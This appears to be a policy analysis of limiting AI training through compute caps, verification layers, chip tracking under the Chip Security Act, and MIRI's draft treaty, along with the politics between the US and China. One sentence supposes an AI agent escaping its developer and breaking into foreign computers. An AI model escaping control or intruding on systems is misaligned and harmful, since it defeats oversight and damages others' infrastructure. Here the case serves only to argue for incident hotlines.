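Private verifiers create another risk of capture. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a statement on the website Capitol Releases. But if AI companies choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many risky mortgage bonds whose issuers paid the agencies. A regulator could avoid this by assigning each company a verifier and setting the fee.

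A government could also use its control over AI systems to retaliate against a company. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street notes that the two sides were still in court over a related dispute when the June order arrived. The government cited a security problem, and the timing doesn't prove retaliation, but outsiders can't rule it out when there are no published criteria for using this power.

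### Thresholds that go out of date

Congress can draft and introduce a bill quickly. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. Passing a bill is harder, and if a statute sets a numerical threshold, Congress has to pass another law whenever the number needs to change.

The usual remedy for an outdated threshold is to let an agency update it. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission this power, but the Commission has not changed the Act's compute threshold. A threshold tied to the size of the largest training run would adjust without anyone having to act. A law could also require the agency to review its threshold every six months and publish its reasons if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

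A delay before a law takes effect causes the same problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would double five times in that period, from about a working week to about 32 weeks. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately to halt an obviously dangerous model, but the government would not yet have the regular testing that might reveal a less obvious one.

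### Legal challenges

A company that loses billions of dollars because of a government order will probably sue. It could argue that the agency exceeded its powers, that it had no fair hearing, or that restricting a model restricts speech. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which makes old statutes a risky basis for new limits on AI. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be much less vulnerable to legal challenge if Congress expressly authorised it, as the SAFE AI Act would do.

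States face a different threat, because Congress can override their laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the earlier draft might also override existing state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

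The three bills now before Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies would have to follow several sets of rules, which costs more than following one. The strictest large state's limit on training could in effect apply to the whole country, unless companies moved their training elsewhere.

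Fair procedure can also conflict with speed. If a company could delay every order until a court had ruled, a dangerous model might stay in use for months. Under US aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a type of aircraft immediately, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and the manufacturer can challenge the order afterwards. An AI law could make the same compromise if it required the agency to publish its reasons within days and set an early date for the hearing.

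## Enforcing limits across borders and through the chip supply

The US government can order an American company to stop a training run, but it has no such power over a developer in Beijing. For a limit to cover both, the US and Chinese governments each need a way to check the other's compliance without trusting it. Computing power is the easiest quantity to check because it comes from chips that are hard to make and, in large numbers, hard to hide.

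### Why computing power leaves physical traces

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, so watching these companies would not account for every chip.

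Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. Including its share of servers and cooling, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them use more power than 100,000 American homes. The table shows how easily MIRI thinks governments could find clusters of different sizes, and how long each cluster would need for a training run. The times are calculated on the assumption that the chips work on 8-bit numbers at half their top speed.

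| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 4 months | 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 years | 28 hours | Intelligence services can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 32 years | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 300 years | 4 months | May be quite difficult |

Governments could enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the level Aguirre proposes, mostly by watching very large data centres. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require them to know about clusters of a thousand chips or fewer.

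### From a chip registry to a site inspection

Verification would start with a registry. Chipmakers would record the serial number of every AI chip as it left the factory, and owners would report each sale or move. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips made with the number owners had declared.

The registry would have to be almost complete. If chipmakers had shipped five million chips and owners could account for 99% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than eight months. Chips sold before the registry existed are the hardest to trace. MIRI suggests making owners report them, checking sales records, monitoring electricity use, and interviewing technicians who build data centres.

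Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the registry. Between visits, seals and cameras could show whether anyone had moved the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

None of these steps needs a new kind of chip. The main difficulty is access, especially to military data centres. MIRI proposes letting sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. This would make an agreement easier to accept but leave more room for suspicion.

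### Confirming what a cluster did

Finding a cluster doesn't show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. It has three parts:

1. Firmware, the software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
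2. The developer keeps a record of each training run that is detailed enough to prove how the run produced those weights.
3. Governments monitor the chip supply so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips.

An inspector would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and used 10,000 of them in a forbidden training run. If the inspector checks 300 chips at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them was used in the run. If the run used only 100 chips, the inspector would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance. Random inspection therefore works much better against large training runs than small ones.

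Shavit's design fails if a chip's owner can tamper with the snapshots. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its own activity | Some versions are common, but not yet secure enough; some older chips may need replacing |
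| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the work the owner declared | Could fit existing chips, but needs more research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chip | Power meters help estimate total computing, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples of the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
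| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, communications and computers | Already exists |

The three layers that need little preparation all depend on people, and Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. A loyal team might keep a secret, and a good liar might deceive an interviewer. The three technical layers could give stronger evidence, but states could probably get around them until there has been substantial research and testing.

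MIRI cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state secretly trying to break them, and installing them in working data centres would take longer. An agreement that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and intelligence services. Inspectors could also require slow network cables between chips, because large-scale training needs much faster connections than answering questions does. That would work with today's chips, as long as nobody found a way to train well over slow connections.

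More layers of checks don't help if they all cover the same sites. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would build a secret one, so its chance of getting caught would be 30%, however good the checks at declared sites were.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring part of the first step, tracking where chips go. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China, and it would not limit what anyone trains.

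The Act was still not law on 8 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on the bill that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

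Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to track chips under the Act as drafted: inspections, statements by companies, or location signals from the chips themselves. Location signals are the strictest option. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because a poor connection could also cause the delay.

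Companies disagree about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do the tracking. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This supports Foster's account, at least for customers who cooperate.

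The law's usefulness would depend largely on the Commerce Department, which would choose the method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger without legal training points out that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" audits, if Commerce chooses audits at all. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Commerce would also have up to a year after the Act became law to introduce the requirement.

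Even precise tracking would not show who is using a chip over the internet or for what. The defence bill partly addresses this by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. An international compute limit would also need to cover chips that stay in the United States and chips that China makes for itself, which the Act does not.

### Why loss and test scores are harder to check abroad

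A model is much easier to hide than the cluster that trained it. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Satellites and power meters can't detect a stored model or measure how well it predicts text.

To check a limit on loss or test scores, inspectors would have to establish which models a country's chips had produced, then run the right version of each one on a secret test. If they missed one of a model's saved versions, they might miss its highest score. To check a compute limit, they would still have to find out what the chips had done, but they wouldn't have to measure how good the resulting models were.

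Rival governments would also be reluctant to give each other access to their best models. A cluster secured by both sides could run the test and reveal only the score, but Baker and colleagues say such clusters still have to be built. The two sides would also have to agree on how thoroughly to test. A government that wanted its developers to continue would have reason to prefer weak tests, as a company would under a domestic cap.

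Post-training makes the problem worse. A training stage of 10²³ FLOP could raise a model's test scores considerably, yet it would take 1,000 H100s only about 28 hours, so inspectors looking for huge data centres might miss it. For these reasons, compute is the more practical basis for a first international cap, even though better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability. Countries that accept embedded evaluators could add limits on loss or test scores later.

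### The treaty drafted at MIRI

MIRI has made the most complete proposal for an international cap. Its researchers want to postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they think could take decades. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training, monitor chips and restrict research, while letting people keep using existing AI.

| Training run | What the treaty would require |
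|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance disclosure of code and data, approved methods only, and written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap. MIRI set its cap below the level used for leading models in 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. A technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It could also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but either the United States or China could veto the change after 30 days.

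Governments would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and those with small clusters could use them remotely after moving them to a larger data centre. Governments would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

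Under the treaty, factories could keep producing chips only if they were monitored. Members could generally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to non-members would be barred by default, which would give governments a practical reason to join.

MIRI chose the limit of 16 chips because they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if training efficiency triples each year, as MIRI assumes, the number of chips that can do the same work in that time falls to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers. To prevent this, the treaty would forbid or closely supervise four kinds of research:

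- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train powerful models outside monitored data centres
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they worked. MIRI thinks this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research.

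A government that discovered an illegal training run in its territory would have to stop and report it. The treaty would presume that unauthorised development above its limits was aimed at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent. Other members would respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could take further steps to disrupt the project. Keeping chips at known sites would make it easier to disable them.

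Acting on a false alarm could be disastrous. Suppose one in 100 suspicious sites hides a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of the real cases but also 5% of the innocent ones. Only about 15% of flagged sites would contain a violation. Evidence this weak justifies an urgent inspection but not an attack. The treaty includes a process for settling disputes before members act.

Two of the treaty's assumptions look weaker than they did in 2025. The first is that existing models could keep running because they did not seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. But by August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were working on. MIRI considers this much harder than detecting a new training run. The second assumption is that inspectors can control research by checking on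 a limited number of skilled people, but interviews with staff reveal less when tens of thousands of AI agents do much of the work.

The cap is also lower than current verification proposals can support. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's cap. A higher cap would be easier to verify but would allow more capable models.

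MIRI accepts that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI and could expose sensitive information to inspectors. For the near term, it instead proposes starting with transparency and trust-building measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### Whether a limit would hand the lead to others

Opponents argue that if only some developers accept a limit, the others will overtake them. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the others are. In 2025, MIRI estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The best open-weight models are Chinese and still trail the leading American models by some months.

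How long a six-month lead lasts depends on the pace of both sides:

| American progress | Chinese progress | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Continues at today's pace | 6 months |
| Falls to half | Continues at today's pace | 12 months |
| Stops | Falls to half | 12 months |
| Falls to half | Falls to three quarters | 24 months |

The last two rows allow for the slowdown in China that Lifland and colleagues expect if American companies slow down. Catching up is also easier than overtaking, since a developer at the frontier has nobody to copy. Nobody knows how large these effects would be.

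The objection is weak against a short delay. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed research wait would use up about two months, or a third of a six-month lead. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, which is two to four times that lead. A delay that long would require Chinese developers to slow down too, or American companies to accept losing first place.

Export controls could lengthen the lead. The defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Current rules allow case-by-case sales of the H200, which is one generation older. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Such controls can slow Chinese developers but can't stop those who use smuggled, older or Chinese-made chips.

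Open-weight models create a different kind of leakage, because people in any country can copy and run them. If a US law stopped American companies from selling models above a certain level, their customers could switch to a foreign open-weight model unless the law covered that too. The MIRI treaty restricts further training of models that are already public but does not try to recall them.

### Talks with China and the G20

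Democrats pressed President Trump over AI export controls as he met President Xi in the United States in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

A hotline could keep an accident from looking like an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, US officials could explain what had happened and help stop the agent. But a hotline does not limit training or give inspectors access to a data centre. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles until 1972.

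The two governments are also in conflict over chips. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls. The controls give Washington something to trade, but Beijing may see a proposed limit on training as another attempt to hold China back. MIRI's treaty would offer China access to chips in return for inspections, which is close to the opposite of current US policy.

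Britain has proposed a compact among the G20 major economies. Its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so it would cover most of the chip supply chain. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, is not a member. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing a treaty, as it does under the nuclear non-proliferation regime. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so each country would still have to pass its own laws to enforce a limit.

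### Limits at home first, or only together

Aguirre's plan in *Compute accounting technical details* starts with a US pause, which the government may lift if talks fail to bring other countries in. In that case, the US would have lost part of its lead during the talks. With a six-month lead, the talks would have to move quickly.

Amodei also starts with the United States, and argues that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead. This is plausible for delays of a few months. Domestic limits would also let regulators find out which measurements work before asking other governments to accept them.

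MIRI's researchers reply that a halt has to include every country, because otherwise the less cautious developers will carry on towards superintelligence. They estimate that even an agreement between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. This is a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a weaker one against a short delay, which can be useful even if nobody else joins.

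A government could combine the two approaches by limiting its own developers for a fixed period and making any extension depend on other countries joining. Before the period ended, it would need to know whether those countries were complying, and the technical means to find out are still years away. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programmes and paying experts to try to defeat the verification equipment. American and British data centres could host the first trials before any treaty is agreed. Chinese engineers would have to be able to take the equipment apart and test it before China could rely on it.
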